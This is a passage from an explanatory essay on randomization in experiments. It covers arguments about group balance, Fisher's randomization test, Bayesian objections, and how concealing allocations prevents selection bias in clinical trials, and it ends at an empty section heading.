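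Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, describes a trial in which 29 patients with enuresis (bed-wetting) each spent 14 days on a drug and 14 days on a placebo. They had 2.17 more dry nights on average with the drug. Because each patient took both treatments, the analysis can compare patients with themselves, which gives a confidence interval of 0.91 to 3.43. Senn then analysed the same numbers as if they had come from two separate groups of patients. The interval widened to between 0.24 and 4.10 because this analysis also had to allow for differences between the people in the two groups. The ordinary analysis of a randomized trial always makes this allowance. If researchers knew that their groups were perfectly balanced, they would have to use a different analysis, because the ordinary one would give too wide an interval.

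Worrall's objection succeeds only if hidden causes make the groups differ from each other without also making the patients within each group differ. In *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, Senn considers the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and argues that a strong hidden cause will usually increase both. Suppose 20 out of 40 patients carry an unknown gene that completely determines the outcome. The gene would create a gap between two groups of 20 with no variation inside either only if all the carriers landed in the same group. The probability of that in a random draw is about one in 69 billion. Under a deterministic rule, the probability depends on how the rule is related to the gene, which nobody knows.

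Worrall can still say that the hidden causes are unbalanced in some definite way in the actual trial, whatever happens on average. Senn compares this to a bet that a red die and a black die will add up to 10. Three of the 36 combinations do, so the probability is 1/12. It is still 1/12 if someone has already rolled the red die and covered it up, even though the covered die shows a definite number. If the players see the red die, the probability becomes 1/6 if it shows 4, 5 or 6, and zero if it shows less. Hidden causes are like the covered die. Once researchers have measured an important cause, Senn thinks it is a mistake to ignore the measurement just because the trial was randomized.

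Senn's reply is weaker when a few outcomes are extreme. In the RAND health experiment, an American trial of health insurance, one participant had an extremely expensive pregnancy. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the tropics revisited*, explains that the result then depends mainly on which group that person is assigned to, even if there are thousands of other participants. The variation within the groups is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the result, because the group without that person shows no costs that high. Researchers therefore cannot always trust the calculated interval, though Deaton notes that other methods of estimating an average have the same problem.

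### Three meanings of balance

Part of the disagreement is about what "balance" means. *Why Experimental Balance Is Still a Reason to Randomize* (Martinez and Teira, 2024) distinguishes three versions. *Millean* balance, named after the philosopher John Stuart Mill, means that the groups are alike in every other cause before the treatment starts. *Fisherian* balance means using the variation in the results to measure the influence of the uncontrolled causes afterwards. *Efficiency* balance, which is what Kasy wants, means choosing the allocation that gives the most accurate estimate under the experimenter's prior. Martinez and Teira accept that Worrall is right about Millean balance, but argue that a sound conclusion doesn't require it.

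Martinez and Teira compare two trials. In trial A, each of 71 patients takes both treatments in turn, so genes and other lasting traits are the same on both sides. In trial B, each of 37 patients takes only one treatment, and the two groups may well differ in these traits. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect is 0.10 to 0.23 in trial A and 0.02 to 0.74 in trial B, more than five times as wide. Having about half as many patients would by itself make the interval only about 40 per cent wider, so most of the extra width must come from other sources, chiefly the differences between patients that trial A removes. Martinez and Teira consider trial B valid but less precise. Its results support the existence of an effect but leave its size very uncertain.

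Maziarz thinks they concede too much to Worrall. He argues that randomization does balance the other causes "in the statistical sense", because a large imbalance in their combined influence is unlikely and researchers can calculate how unlikely. Without this balance, estimates would be consistently off in the same direction, and no later analysis of the variation could correct them. This seems right, but it concerns the causes' combined influence and the probability of an imbalance. Worrall denied that a draw can be relied on to balance each individual cause in a single trial, and Maziarz does not show that it can.

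The same dispute has recently come up in research on psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* repeats Deaton and Cartwright's warning that a single trial can be unbalanced, especially a small one. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, on trials whose participants can tell what they have taken, replies to a critic who argues for this reason that randomized trials are not the "gold standard". Much like Senn, it argues that random assignment prevents unmeasured confounding even though it doesn't make the groups exactly alike, and that the standard error accounts for the chance differences between them.

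### Balancing what can be measured

Experimenters can combine deliberate matching with a random draw by grouping similar participants and drawing separately within each group, which is called stratifying or blocking. Worrall and Urbach instead compare matching with a simple draw. Senn sums up Fisher's advice as "balance what you can and randomise what you can't". Larroulet Philippi cites a survey in which most researchers in development economics had stratified.

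In the four-patient trial, suppose the doctor can tell that A and B are in poor health and C and D are in better health. One coin toss decides which of A and B gets the treatment, and another decides between C and D. This leaves four possible allocations, with errors of −4, 2, −2 and 4. The errors still average zero, so the estimate is still unbiased. But the two worst allocations, with errors of −6 and 6, can no longer occur, and the expected squared error falls from 18.7 to 10.

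Experimenters can handle only a limited number of traits in this way. Deaton and Cartwright calculate that five traits with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, far more than most trials have participants. Medical trials have another difficulty, which Senn says the critics persistently miss. Patients enter a trial as they fall ill, and some finish before others start. Experimenters therefore cannot match them in advance, have a panel of doctors divide them into similar groups, as Urbach proposed, or draw again if the groups look uneven. They can still stratify by a few traits, most often the hospital. Each hospital then has its own list of assignments, in which every four places, for example, contain two of each treatment in random order.

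Researchers can also correct for measured traits in the analysis. If one group in an asthma trial contains more patients who take steroids, they can compare treated and untreated patients among the steroid users, do the same among the rest, and combine the two results. In Lindley's trial with 80 patients, this would have shown that the treatment was harmful if anyone had recorded which kind each patient was. The correction reduces precision slightly because the subgroups are of unequal size. According to Senn, the expected loss compared with perfect balance is equivalent to losing one patient per trait. A trial of 200 patients that corrects for five traits would be about as precise as a perfectly balanced one with 195.

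Urbach asks why, once the experimenter has balanced the measured traits, a draw should be used for the rest instead of something like the side on which patients part their hair. Larroulet Philippi replies that an allocation can go wrong in two ways. One is bad luck, which affects both methods equally. The other is a systematic connection between the rule and some cause of the outcome, which a draw cannot have. A researcher from Boston who sorts people in India by letters in their surnames may not know that surnames are related to caste. Or the researcher may sort people by when they arrive at the survey office, which seems harmless, because of an unconscious preference for having punctual people in the treated group.

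Experts have made mistakes of this kind. In 1991 the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used Americans' quarter of birth to estimate the effect of schooling on wages. Compulsory schooling laws linked quarter of birth to years of schooling, and it seemed unrelated to anything else that affects wages. Many leading researchers agreed. Two decades later, Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that season of birth is related to other influences on wages. The 1991 study was not an experiment, and Larroulet Philippi knows of no experiment that has used a rule like Urbach's in place of a draw. But the researchers trusted quarter of birth because they had no evidence against it, which is the same reason Urbach gives for trusting the hair parting.

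A random draw has less advantage over an assignment rule when the researcher knows a lot about the rule, and it would have none if the researcher knew everything about it. Otherwise, a trial with a draw is stronger evidence than the same trial with a rule that looks harmless, because the result has one fewer alternative explanation. Larroulet Philippi intends this argument to be acceptable to Bayesians, since it doesn't rely on significance tests.

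Senn also objects that patients choosing between unlabelled groups A and B may prefer one letter, just as people who guess a playing card name red cards more often than black. If 80 of 100 patients picked A, the trial would be only as precise as one with 64 patients divided equally.

### Precision and other populations

Deaton and Cartwright accept that random assignment gives an unbiased estimate, but doubt that this matters as much as people think, because a single estimate can still be far off. They argue that experimenters who know the other causes well enough to control them, as many do in laboratories, should control them instead of randomizing. William Gosset, who ran experiments for the Guinness brewery and published as "Student", never accepted Fisher's case for randomizing field trials. Deaton and Cartwright think he was right that his own systematic layouts gave more precise estimates.

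Senn gives an example of how a systematic order can be better than a random one. Suppose results improve steadily during a trial of 100 patients, perhaps because the staff are learning. If the treatments follow the repeating order ABBA, patients on A and patients on B have the same average place in the queue. Tossing a coin to decide the order within each successive pair typically leaves a difference of about 0.14 places, and strict alternation, ABAB, leaves a difference of one place. So ABBA is best if a steady trend is the only worry, but tossing coins is only slightly worse, and alternation, which is just as systematic as ABBA, is much worse than either.

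Deaton and Cartwright's other main criticism is that a trial's results may not hold elsewhere. A treatment usually needs other conditions to work, which they call *support factors*. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic cannot improve the children's health where there is no working clinic. The average effect in a trial therefore depends on how common the support factors are among its participants. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates, from a range of countries, of how conditional payments like these affect school attendance. All but four are positive, but they range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Even if every estimate were exactly right for the place it came from, a government elsewhere would not know which effect to expect.

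Stratification can help here too. Suppose a treatment adds 4 points to the scores of people under 60 and 1 point to the scores of older people. A trial with equal numbers of each will find an average effect of 2.5. In a town where 80 per cent of the patients are over 60, the average would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6. This calculation assumes that age is the only relevant difference between the town's patients and those in the trial. If the effect also depends on something that nobody recorded, such as how well patients follow instructions, 1.6 may be wrong, and the random assignment in the original trial does not correct it. Researchers began to develop formal tools for this kind of adjustment in the late 2000s, according to *Transporting*, an introduction to such methods for epidemiologists.

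## How known chances make a significance test possible

Fisher had another use for the draw that does not depend on how similar the groups are. An experimenter who draws an allocation at random knows the probability of every possible allocation. He can therefore calculate how often luck alone would give a result as striking as his, even if he knows nothing about what else affects the outcome. This calculation is a *significance test*. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the treatment does nothing, and produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

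### Eight cups of tea

In *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher explained the idea with the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four where the milk went in first.

There are (8 × 7 × 6 × 5)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, and only one of them is completely right. She can get exactly three right in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, because there are four ways to pick three of the four milk-first cups and four ways to pick one of the others.

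| Milk-first cups she finds | Selections | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

A perfect score has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. If she makes one mistake and finds only three, her result is unremarkable, with a p-value of 17/70, or about 0.24. This includes the 1/70 chance of a perfect score, because a p-value covers every result at least as extreme as the one observed.

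The test requires no assumptions about how the lady guesses. She may like to pick the first four cups, or every other cup. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, point out that her chance of a perfect score by luck is still 1/70, because the experimenter made every order equally likely.

Suppose instead that he writes down an order that looks random to him. Many people think that frequent switching looks random, so there may be a one-in-four chance that he alternates, starting with milk. A woman who cannot taste the difference but guesses that order would then get a perfect score a quarter of the time. Her true probability of a perfect score depends on his habits and what she knows about them, and nobody can calculate it.

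The French physician Charles Richet had used a similar method in the 1880s to look for telepathy. One person drew a playing card at random and concentrated on it, and another guessed the suit. Luck alone should make a quarter of the guesses correct, or about 732 of Richet's 2,927, but 789 were correct. *The origin of randomization*, a historical essay on Fisher and his predecessors, calculates a p-value of 0.015. This is evidence that the result wasn't just luck, but it doesn't distinguish telepathy from a badly shuffled pack or a trick.

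### From teacups to patients

The same method works for a medical trial. In the four-patient trial, suppose the draw selects B and D for treatment. They score 4 and 12, and the untreated patients, A and C, score 0 and 4. The treated patients average 8 and the others 2, a difference of 6. If the treatment has no effect on anyone, each patient would have had the same score in either group. The doctor can then fill in the unobserved half of the table and work out the difference that every other allocation would have produced.

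| Treated | Difference if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|
| A, B | −6 |
| A, C | −6 |
| A, D | 2 |
| B, C | −2 |
| B, D (drawn) | 6 |
| C, D | 6 |

Two of the six allocations give a difference of at least 6, so the p-value is 1/3. The treatment does work in this example, but the trial is too small to show it. With six equally likely allocations, no result can have a p-value below 1/6.

Fisher illustrated the method with Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, each with one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized plant. The differences in height added up to 314 eighths of an inch in favour of the crossed plants. If crossing has no effect and a coin decides which plant in each pair is in which position, every difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, ways to assign the signs, and 863 of them give a total of 314 or more.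 Doubling this to include equally large totals in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.053. Darwin had not tossed a coin, so the calculation only illustrates the method. The standard t-test, which assumes that the differences follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, gave a very similar answer. According to *The origin of randomization*, Fisher mainly wanted to show that experimenters who randomize can use the standard test without relying on that assumption.

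A trial that treats 20 of 40 patients has about 138 billion possible assignments. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Randomization Inference*, a guide for social scientists, explains that the p-value is exact if the researcher can list every possible assignment. Otherwise, a computer can closely approximate it using several thousand assignments drawn at random.

Statisticians call this procedure a randomization test or a permutation test, often interchangeably. Hemerik and Goeman use "permutation test" only for data that come from random sampling. Their example, also from Fisher, compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nobody assigned these men a nationality, so the probabilities must come from assuming that both groups are random samples. The arithmetic is much the same in both tests, but in a randomized trial the experimenter creates the probabilities by randomizing.

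Bailey (2012), in *Randomization 50 years after Fisher*, calls the tea-tasting story "a red herring" because most experimenters also want to estimate how large a difference is. Repeating the test for different effect sizes can help with this. To check whether the treatment adds 2 points to everyone's score, a researcher subtracts 2 from each treated patient's score and repeats the calculation. The effects that the test does not reject make up a confidence interval. However, each of these hypotheses specifies the effect on every patient, so if a treatment helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the null hypothesis that it does nothing to anyone is false even though the average effect is zero.

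### Allocations chosen by hand

A doctor might test a useless treatment on eight patients, all in different states of health, by giving it to the four fittest. Of the 70 possible allocations, this one produces the largest difference in favour of the treatment, so the test gives a p-value of 1/70. Repeating the trial in this way would give the same result every time, although a p-value that low should occur in only one in 70 trials of a useless treatment.

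Bailey gives a real example in which the choice worked against the treatment. In a trial of extra milk for schoolchildren in Lanarkshire, Scotland, chance should have decided which children in each school got the milk, but the teachers gave it to the most undernourished. A calculation that treats every allocation as equally likely would not describe what those teachers did.

A significance test needs more than a small amount of chance. Bailey also describes two biologists who compared the effects of two environments on 74 flour beetles. They tossed a coin to choose the first treatment, which left only two possible plans, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/2 whatever the beetles did. Kasy's best allocation has the same problem if the only random step is a final coin toss, so anyone who wants a test needs his compromise, which is to draw at random from a longer list of allocations.

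### The likelihood objection

Suppose two experimenters serve tea in the same order, with four cups of each kind. The first drew the order at random from the 70 possible orders with four of each. The second tossed a coin for each cup, which could have produced any of 256 orders, and happened to get this one. Neither tells the woman how he chose the order, and she labels all eight cups correctly for both. The p-value is 1/70 for the first experimenter and 1/256 for the second, although the cups and answers are identical.

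A Bayesian thinks this difference makes no sense. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. If the woman can always taste the difference, the probability of her eight answers is 1. If she guesses each cup as though tossing a coin, it is 1/256. The data therefore favour ability over guessing by 256 to 1 in both experiments. This ratio does not depend on which other orders the experimenters might have served.

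Lindley states the general principle that, once the data have been collected, the likelihood contains all the information they provide about the unknown quantity. He derives it from the conditionality principle and a second principle, that relabelling the possible results cannot change what they show. He also objects to testing a null hypothesis without an alternative in mind. Rare events sometimes happen, so an improbable result is a reason to give up a hypothesis only if some other hypothesis makes it much more probable.

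The Indian statistician Debabrata Basu gave this objection its sharpest form in *Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data* (1980). Part of the paper is a conversation between three people, which the commentary *Basu on Randomization Tests* (2011) describes as typical of Basu's habit of pushing simple examples to extremes. One of the three, a scientist with 15 pairs of subjects, admits that he did not randomize and instead tried hard to achieve "a perfect balance" between the treatment and control groups.

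The scientist's confession raises a difficulty for Fisher's test. Suppose the treated subject does better in all 15 pairs. If a coin toss decided who was treated in each pair, the p-value is 1/32,768, which is very strong evidence against the null hypothesis. If the scientist chose the same allocation by careful balancing, there are no known probabilities from which to calculate a p-value, even though he took more trouble than the coin-tosser to make the comparison fair. Basu concludes that the test is "not logically viable".

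The scientist's results may still be good evidence, but their strength depends on how well he balanced the pairs, which his colleagues have to take on trust. They can interpret the coin-tosser's results without knowing how good his judgement is. Suppes (1983) adds in *Arguments for Randomizing* that balancing by intuition would have been much harder with 200 or 500 pairs.

Basu also asked whether a scientist is playing "something like a poker game against Mother Nature", a line that Senn (2014) quotes in *Fisher's game with the devil*. Nature isn't trying to defeat the scientist, so a scientist who knows something about nature might do best to use that knowledge. But the coin keeps the scientist's own choices from affecting the p-value of 1/32,768, which does not assume a hostile opponent.

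Basu thought that Fisher had abandoned the test, because in 1960 Fisher complained of "somewhat extravagant claims" for tests of this kind. *The origin of randomization* sides with the statisticians Oscar Kempthorne and Donald Rubin, who thought that Basu had read too much into the complaint. Fisher was mainly objecting to people who used such tests with assumed probabilities and no physical draw.

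### Suppes's urn

The Bayesian argument assumes a likelihood. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who called himself a semi-Bayesian, asked what justifies that assumption. In his example, an urn holds 50 balls, either 15 black and 35 white or the reverse. A player draws a ball twelve times, putting it back each time, and then must bet a hundred dollars on which mixture the urn holds. Suppes says he would insist that the balls be thoroughly mixed before the first draw and after every draw, and would want to supervise the mixing himself.

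With mixing, the probability of black on each draw is 0.7 for the mostly black urn and 0.3 for the other. If eight of the twelve balls drawn are black, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 30 to 1, in favour of the mostly black urn. Without mixing, whoever filled the urn may have put the black balls on top. Someone who reached only the top layer would then draw black balls from either urn, and could draw the same one repeatedly, so even twelve black draws would not be evidence of which urn it was.

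Bayesians usually tolerate different priors because enough data will bring people's beliefs closer together. Different likelihoods are more serious. If one player believes the balls are mixed and another believes the top layer is always black, a hundred black balls in a row will convince the first player that most of the balls are black, but not the second. Physically mixing the balls gives both players a reason to use the same likelihood.

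Suppes does not think every experiment needs randomization. Some psychologists follow one person through 10,000 trials to test a theory that specifies how the probability of each response depends on the one before. They can calculate the likelihood from the theory, without random sampling. Physicists often have a detailed theory too, but researchers in medicine and the social sciences usually don't.

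### Rubin on how patients come to be treated

Suppes's urn is a case of random sampling. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, had already given a similar argument for random assignment. For Rubin, a Bayesian who estimates a treatment's effect has to predict the missing half of the table of potential outcomes. The full data include who was treated as well as how they did, so the likelihood has two factors:

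Likelihood = probability of this allocation, given the patients × probability of the observed scores, given the patients and the allocation

If the doctor draws at random from the six allocations of four patients, the first factor is 1/6 whatever the patients are like. It is therefore the same under every hypothesis and cancels out, as the objection requires. If the doctor instead picks C and D after an unrecorded examination, and tends to favour fit patients, the choice itself is evidence that C and D were already healthier, so the first factor does not cancel. A Bayesian analyst then has to model how the doctor chooses, and the answer will depend on that model.

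Rubin calls an assignment mechanism *ignorable* if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values. Both a random draw and a deterministic rule, such as treating everyone aged 60 or over, are ignorable, but he notes that ignorable mechanisms are not all equally useful. Suppose that under the age rule, the treated patients are 20 years older on average and take 12 days to recover, against 10 days for the untreated. If each extra decade of age adds one day to recovery, the treatment does nothing. If it adds two days, the treatment saves two days. No patients of the same age received different treatments, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which age effect is right and must rely on a prior. Under a classical randomized design, the conclusion depends much less on the prior.

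With Lindley's haphazard allocation, the first factor cancels only if the experimenter is right that nothing relevant and unrecorded influenced the choice. A draw gives other people a reason to accept this without relying on the experimenter's judgement.

### What each side keeps

In 2008 the statistician Larry Wasserman counted randomized experiments among the great contributions of statistics, and wrote that they "don't really have a place in Bayesian inference". He considered this a serious deficiency in Bayesian methods. The Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman (2008) answered in *Rejoinder* that randomization had a place in chapter 7 of his textbook. By 2013 Wasserman had changed his mind, writing that a Bayesian can calculate an answer without randomization, but that it will be highly sensitive to the prior. This was Rubin's argument, and Gelman agreed with it. Gelman (2014) later called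 the exchange progress, but in the same post he wrote that he hates "the so-called Fisher randomization test".

Someone can consistently want the draw and dislike the test. The two tea experiments with identical cups and answers are a good reason to doubt that a p-value measures the strength of evidence, but not to arrange the cups by hand. The likelihood objection shows that a Bayesian can leave the draw out of the calculation, but Rubin's two factors show that this is safe only when something like a draw has taken place.

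Those who side with Fisher keep a probability that does not depend on a model of the patients, which is hard to get in other ways. In *Rejoinder*, Gelman notes that physicists' past 95 per cent intervals for physical constants contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time. The mathematics was correct, but the physicists had assumed the wrong probabilities for their errors. Gelman suspects that Bayesian intervals would have done no better.

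The Bayesians are right that a p-value alone is not enough to decide what to believe. A perfect score with the tea and Richet's 789 correct guesses have almost the same p-value, 0.014 and 0.015. Most people would be willing to believe the woman but would still doubt the telepathy, because they already thought it more likely that someone can taste a difference between cups of tea than read minds.

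## How an unpredictable allocation stops people steering a trial

In most medical trials, doctors choose which patients to enrol, one at a time, and chance decides the treatment only among those enrolled. Suppose a doctor knows that the next entry on a random list is the new drug. A frail man comes to the clinic, and it is not clear whether he is well enough to take part. If she hopes the drug will do well, she may turn him away, or ask him to come back next week, when the next entry may be the placebo. Or she may describe the trial to him less warmly than she would to a fitter patient. The drug group then ends up healthier than the placebo group, even though the list was random.

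Statisticians call this *selection bias*. The statistician David Cox, in the James Lind Library's *Randomization for concealment* (2009), explains that it works through borderline decisions about who is suitable, whether or not the doctor is aware of it. So besides a random list, a trial needs *allocation concealment*, which means keeping those who enrol participants from knowing the next assignment. Concealment protects the trial until a patient has an assignment. After that, the protection comes from *blinding*, which means keeping patients, carers or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. A trial that compares surgery with physiotherapy can conceal upcoming assignments even though it can't blind the surgeon.

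### Why alternation fails

The simplest fair-looking rule is alternation, in which the first patient gets the treatment, the second does not, the third does, and so on. It keeps the groups the same size and seems to leave nothing to anyone's judgement. Doctors used it long before Fisher, and the health researcher Iain Chalmers traces its history in the James Lind Library's *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation* (2010). In 1816 an army surgeon reported using it to test bloodletting. In 1854 Thomas Graham Balfour described dividing 151 boys this way to test whether belladonna prevents scarlet fever, and explained that he did it "to avoid the imputation of selection".

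Alternation fails because anyone who knows the last assignment also knows the next one. In a trial of serum for pneumonia by Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), published in 1934, the groups were of unequal size, which showed that the doctors had not kept to the rule. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill complained about this in an internal memorandum, but his 1937 textbook still recommended alternation, with "no departure from this rule being allowed". In a wartime trial of patulin, a treatment for colds, the MRC tried to make the order harder to follow by rotating patients among two drug groups and two placebo groups, each known by a letter. One of the designers told Chalmers that they did not always remember what the letters stood for.

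### The streptomycin trial

The MRC's next attempt, which enrolled its first patients in 1947, became the most famous randomized trial. It compared the antibiotic streptomycin plus bed rest with bed rest alone in patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. Yoshioka (1998) reprints the official description in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*. Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate list of assignments for each sex at each hospital. The assignments were kept in sealed envelopes that showed only the hospital's name and a number, and neither the investigators nor the coordinator knew the order. The central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted the patient. Inside was a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control.

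The doctors were under great pressure to steer the trial. Tuberculosis killed about 25,000 people a year in Britain, there was far too little streptomycin, and a black market had appeared. When one physician tried to get a patient into the trial, the secretary to Philip Hart, who had helped design it, advised against taking such cases because "we don't decide whether the case is to be a treated one". A senior physician who caught tuberculosis did get the drug, but from supplies outside the trial. Yoshioka concludes that protecting admissions from outside pressure was as important a reason for the scheme as Hill's wish for comparable groups.

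Chalmers argues that the advance was concealing the assignments rather than using random numbers. In a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, *Why transition from alternation to randomisation in clinical trials was made* (1999), he writes that the results of the streptomycin trial would have been no less valid if it had used alternation and managed, "against the odds", to hide it. This seems right as far as selection bias goes, but hiding it would have been very unlikely to succeed. Patients on streptomycin were usually in different wards from the controls, so under alternation anyone who saw where the last patient went could have worked out the next assignment.

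The James Lind Library's *J Guy Scadding and the move from alternation to randomization* goes further and denies that randomization has any statistical advantage over strict alternation. That claim is too strong, because Fisher's test needs the probabilities that a random draw supplies, and a steady trend in the results can bias a comparison based on strict alternation even when everyone follows the sequence.

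### Guessing the next assignment

A concealed list may still be partly predictable. In 1957 the statisticians David Blackwell and J. L. Hodges treated recruitment as a guessing game. The recruiter knows the method of assignment and every assignment so far, and guesses the next one before choosing a patient. They measured a method's weakness by the number of correct guesses the best possible guesser can expect. If an independent coin toss decides each assignment, the recruiter can expect to be right half the time, whatever the strategy. If the groups have to end up the same size, the best strategy is to guess whichever treatment has come up less often, and to toss a coin when both have come up equally often.

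Take a block of four places with two of each treatment, in an order drawn from the six possible ones. The first guess has a probability of 1/2 of being right. If the first patient gets A, the three remaining places hold one A and two Bs, so the guesser says B and is right with probability 2/3. There is a one-in-three chance that the first two patients get the same treatment, which makes the third assignment certain. Otherwise the third guess is a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The fourth assignment is always certain. Therefore:

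Expected correct guesses = 1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 17/6, or about 2.83

With four independent coin tosses the figure is 2.

Correct guesses matter because they let the recruiter create a difference between the groups. Suppose the drug does nothing, half the candidates are fit and will score 6, and the other half are frail and will score 4. The recruiter enrols a fit candidate when she expects the drug and a frail one when she expects the placebo. If she is right a fraction *g* of the time, the average result is:

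Apparent benefit = [6g + 4(1 − g)] − [4g + 6(1 − g)] = 2(2g − 1)

The table applies this to a trial of 100 patients. *A Matching Procedure for Sequential Experiments* (2020) gives the rates of correct guesses for alternation, for a single draw that splits the patients into two groups of 50, and for coin tosses. The other figures follow from the same reasoning. With the "biased coin", which the statistician Bradley Efron proposed in 1971, the next patient gets the treatment that has fewer patients so far with a probability of, for example, 2/3.

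| Method | Correct guesses out of 100 | Average gap in group size after 50 patients | Apparent benefit of a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 100 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Blocks of two | 75 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Blocks of four | 71 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Biased coin (2/3) | 62 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| One draw of 50 and 50 | 56 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Coin toss for each patient | 50 | 5.6 | 0 |

The more a method forces the groups to be even, the easier the next assignment is to guess. If the method is alternation, short blocks or a biased coin, enrolling more patients doesn't reduce the false benefit that steering creates. It does shrink the standard error, so a large trial gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

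In a single large group, making the allocation unpredictable sacrifices very little precision. Blackwell and Hodges calculated that a trial that tosses a coin for each of 104 patients has roughly a 95 per cent chance of being at least as precise as a trial with two equal groups of 50. They also found that the least guessable way to make the groups exactly equal is to toss a coin for each patient until one treatment has no places left. In a block of four, this only reduces the expected number of correct guesses from 2.83 to 2.75.

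Uneven splits waste much more of the sample when patients are spread over many hospitals. Suppose 40 hospitals enrol four patients each, and the analysis compares patients only with others at the same hospital. With coin tosses, all four patients get the same treatment in about one hospital out of eight, and those hospitals contribute nothing to the comparison. On average, uneven splits waste the equivalent of one patient per hospital, or a quarter of the whole trial. This is why trials use blocks even though they make some allocations easier to guess.

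*Selecting a Biased-Coin Design* (2014) notes that a guesser can be certain of the last assignment in a block only if they know the block's length. Researchers can therefore make guessing harder by varying the length, though this adds some administrative work. Minimization gives each new patient whichever treatment makes the groups more alike in recorded traits. *Efficient Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Smallest Selection Bias in Clinical Trials* (2019) reports that it has the same weakness as blocks, since some of its assignments are certain.

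The share of correct guesses is still a standard measure, but it can mislead when the groups are meant to be unequal. If two thirds of the patients are to get the new drug, the best guesser will be right at least two thirds of the time in the long run, as *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments* (2026) proves for designs of this kind. But when each assignment is drawn independently, she can reach two thirds by guessing the new drug every time. Since her guess is the same for every patient, she has no reason to prefer one candidate to another.

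### How recruiters find out

Some recruiters try to guess the next assignment, and others cheat. Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson (2016), in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, found only three studies in which researchers had asked recruiters about this. In one, 4 of 25 doctors and nurses recruiting for trials admitted keeping a log of earlier assignments to try to predict later ones. In another, the epidemiologist Kenneth Schulz talked to more than 400 people at workshops on trial methods, and about half could recall a case in which someone had worked out the assignments. People had held envelopes up to the light, opened them early, compared their weights, enrolled two patients at once and swapped their envelopes, and found the list in the chief investigator's office. These are recollections from people who chose to talk, so they don't show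 how common the practice is.

A doctor's motives determine the direction of the bias. A doctor who wants the new drug to look good will save it for patients who are likely to recover. One who believes in the drug but cares most about her patients will save it for the sickest, which will make the drug look worse than it is. Paludan-Müller and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis they have not tested. Of the 57 publications on trial methods they reviewed, only 11 mentioned that the bias can go in either direction.

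### Trials with and without concealment

If foreknowledge biases trials, poorly concealed trials should give different results from well-concealed ones. In *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues compared 250 trials in pregnancy and childbirth, drawn from 33 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials). They measured treatment effects by the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of an event with treatment divided by the odds without it. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the event is bad, a ratio below 1 means the treatment helps.

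Inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratios by 41 per cent on average, and unclear concealment by 30 per cent. So if well-concealed trials of a treatment gave an odds ratio of 0.80, inadequately concealed ones would give about 0.80 × 0.59, or 0.47, making a modest benefit look much larger.

Later estimates are much smaller. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2012 overview of seven such studies, which put the exaggeration at 7 per cent for inadequate and unclear concealment together. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, combined the results of 41 studies. The odds ratio in poorly concealed trials was 0.92 times that in the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.97. An odds ratio of 0.80 in the other trials would therefore become 0.74 in poorly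 concealed ones. They rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

The results also vary between studies. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 studies, found that high-risk or unclear concealment was associated with significantly larger effects in 11 of 18 studies of yes-or-no outcomes, but in only 1 of 6 studies of continuous outcomes. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* drew on 46 meta-analyses and found no average difference, with a ratio of 1.00 and an interval of 0.96 to 1.04.

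None of these studies randomly assigned trials to good or bad concealment, so their results may be confounded. A team that is careless with envelopes may be careless about other things. The exaggeration also tends to be larger for subjective outcomes, such as pain, than for objective ones, such as death. This is surprising if the bias enters at enrolment, since frail patients are more likely to die as well as to feel ill. Paludan-Müller and colleagues suggest that some studies did not fully separate poor concealment from lack of blinding, or that doctors are worse at predicting deaths.

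The averages may also be too low. Some trials with "unclear" concealment probably concealed their assignments well but failed to report it. And if doctors steer in different directions in different trials, the errors will partly cancel in the average, although each trial's result is still wrong. The evidence therefore supports a modest exaggeration on average, but gives little idea of how far foreknowledge distorted any particular trial.

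### Swijtink on choosing by hand

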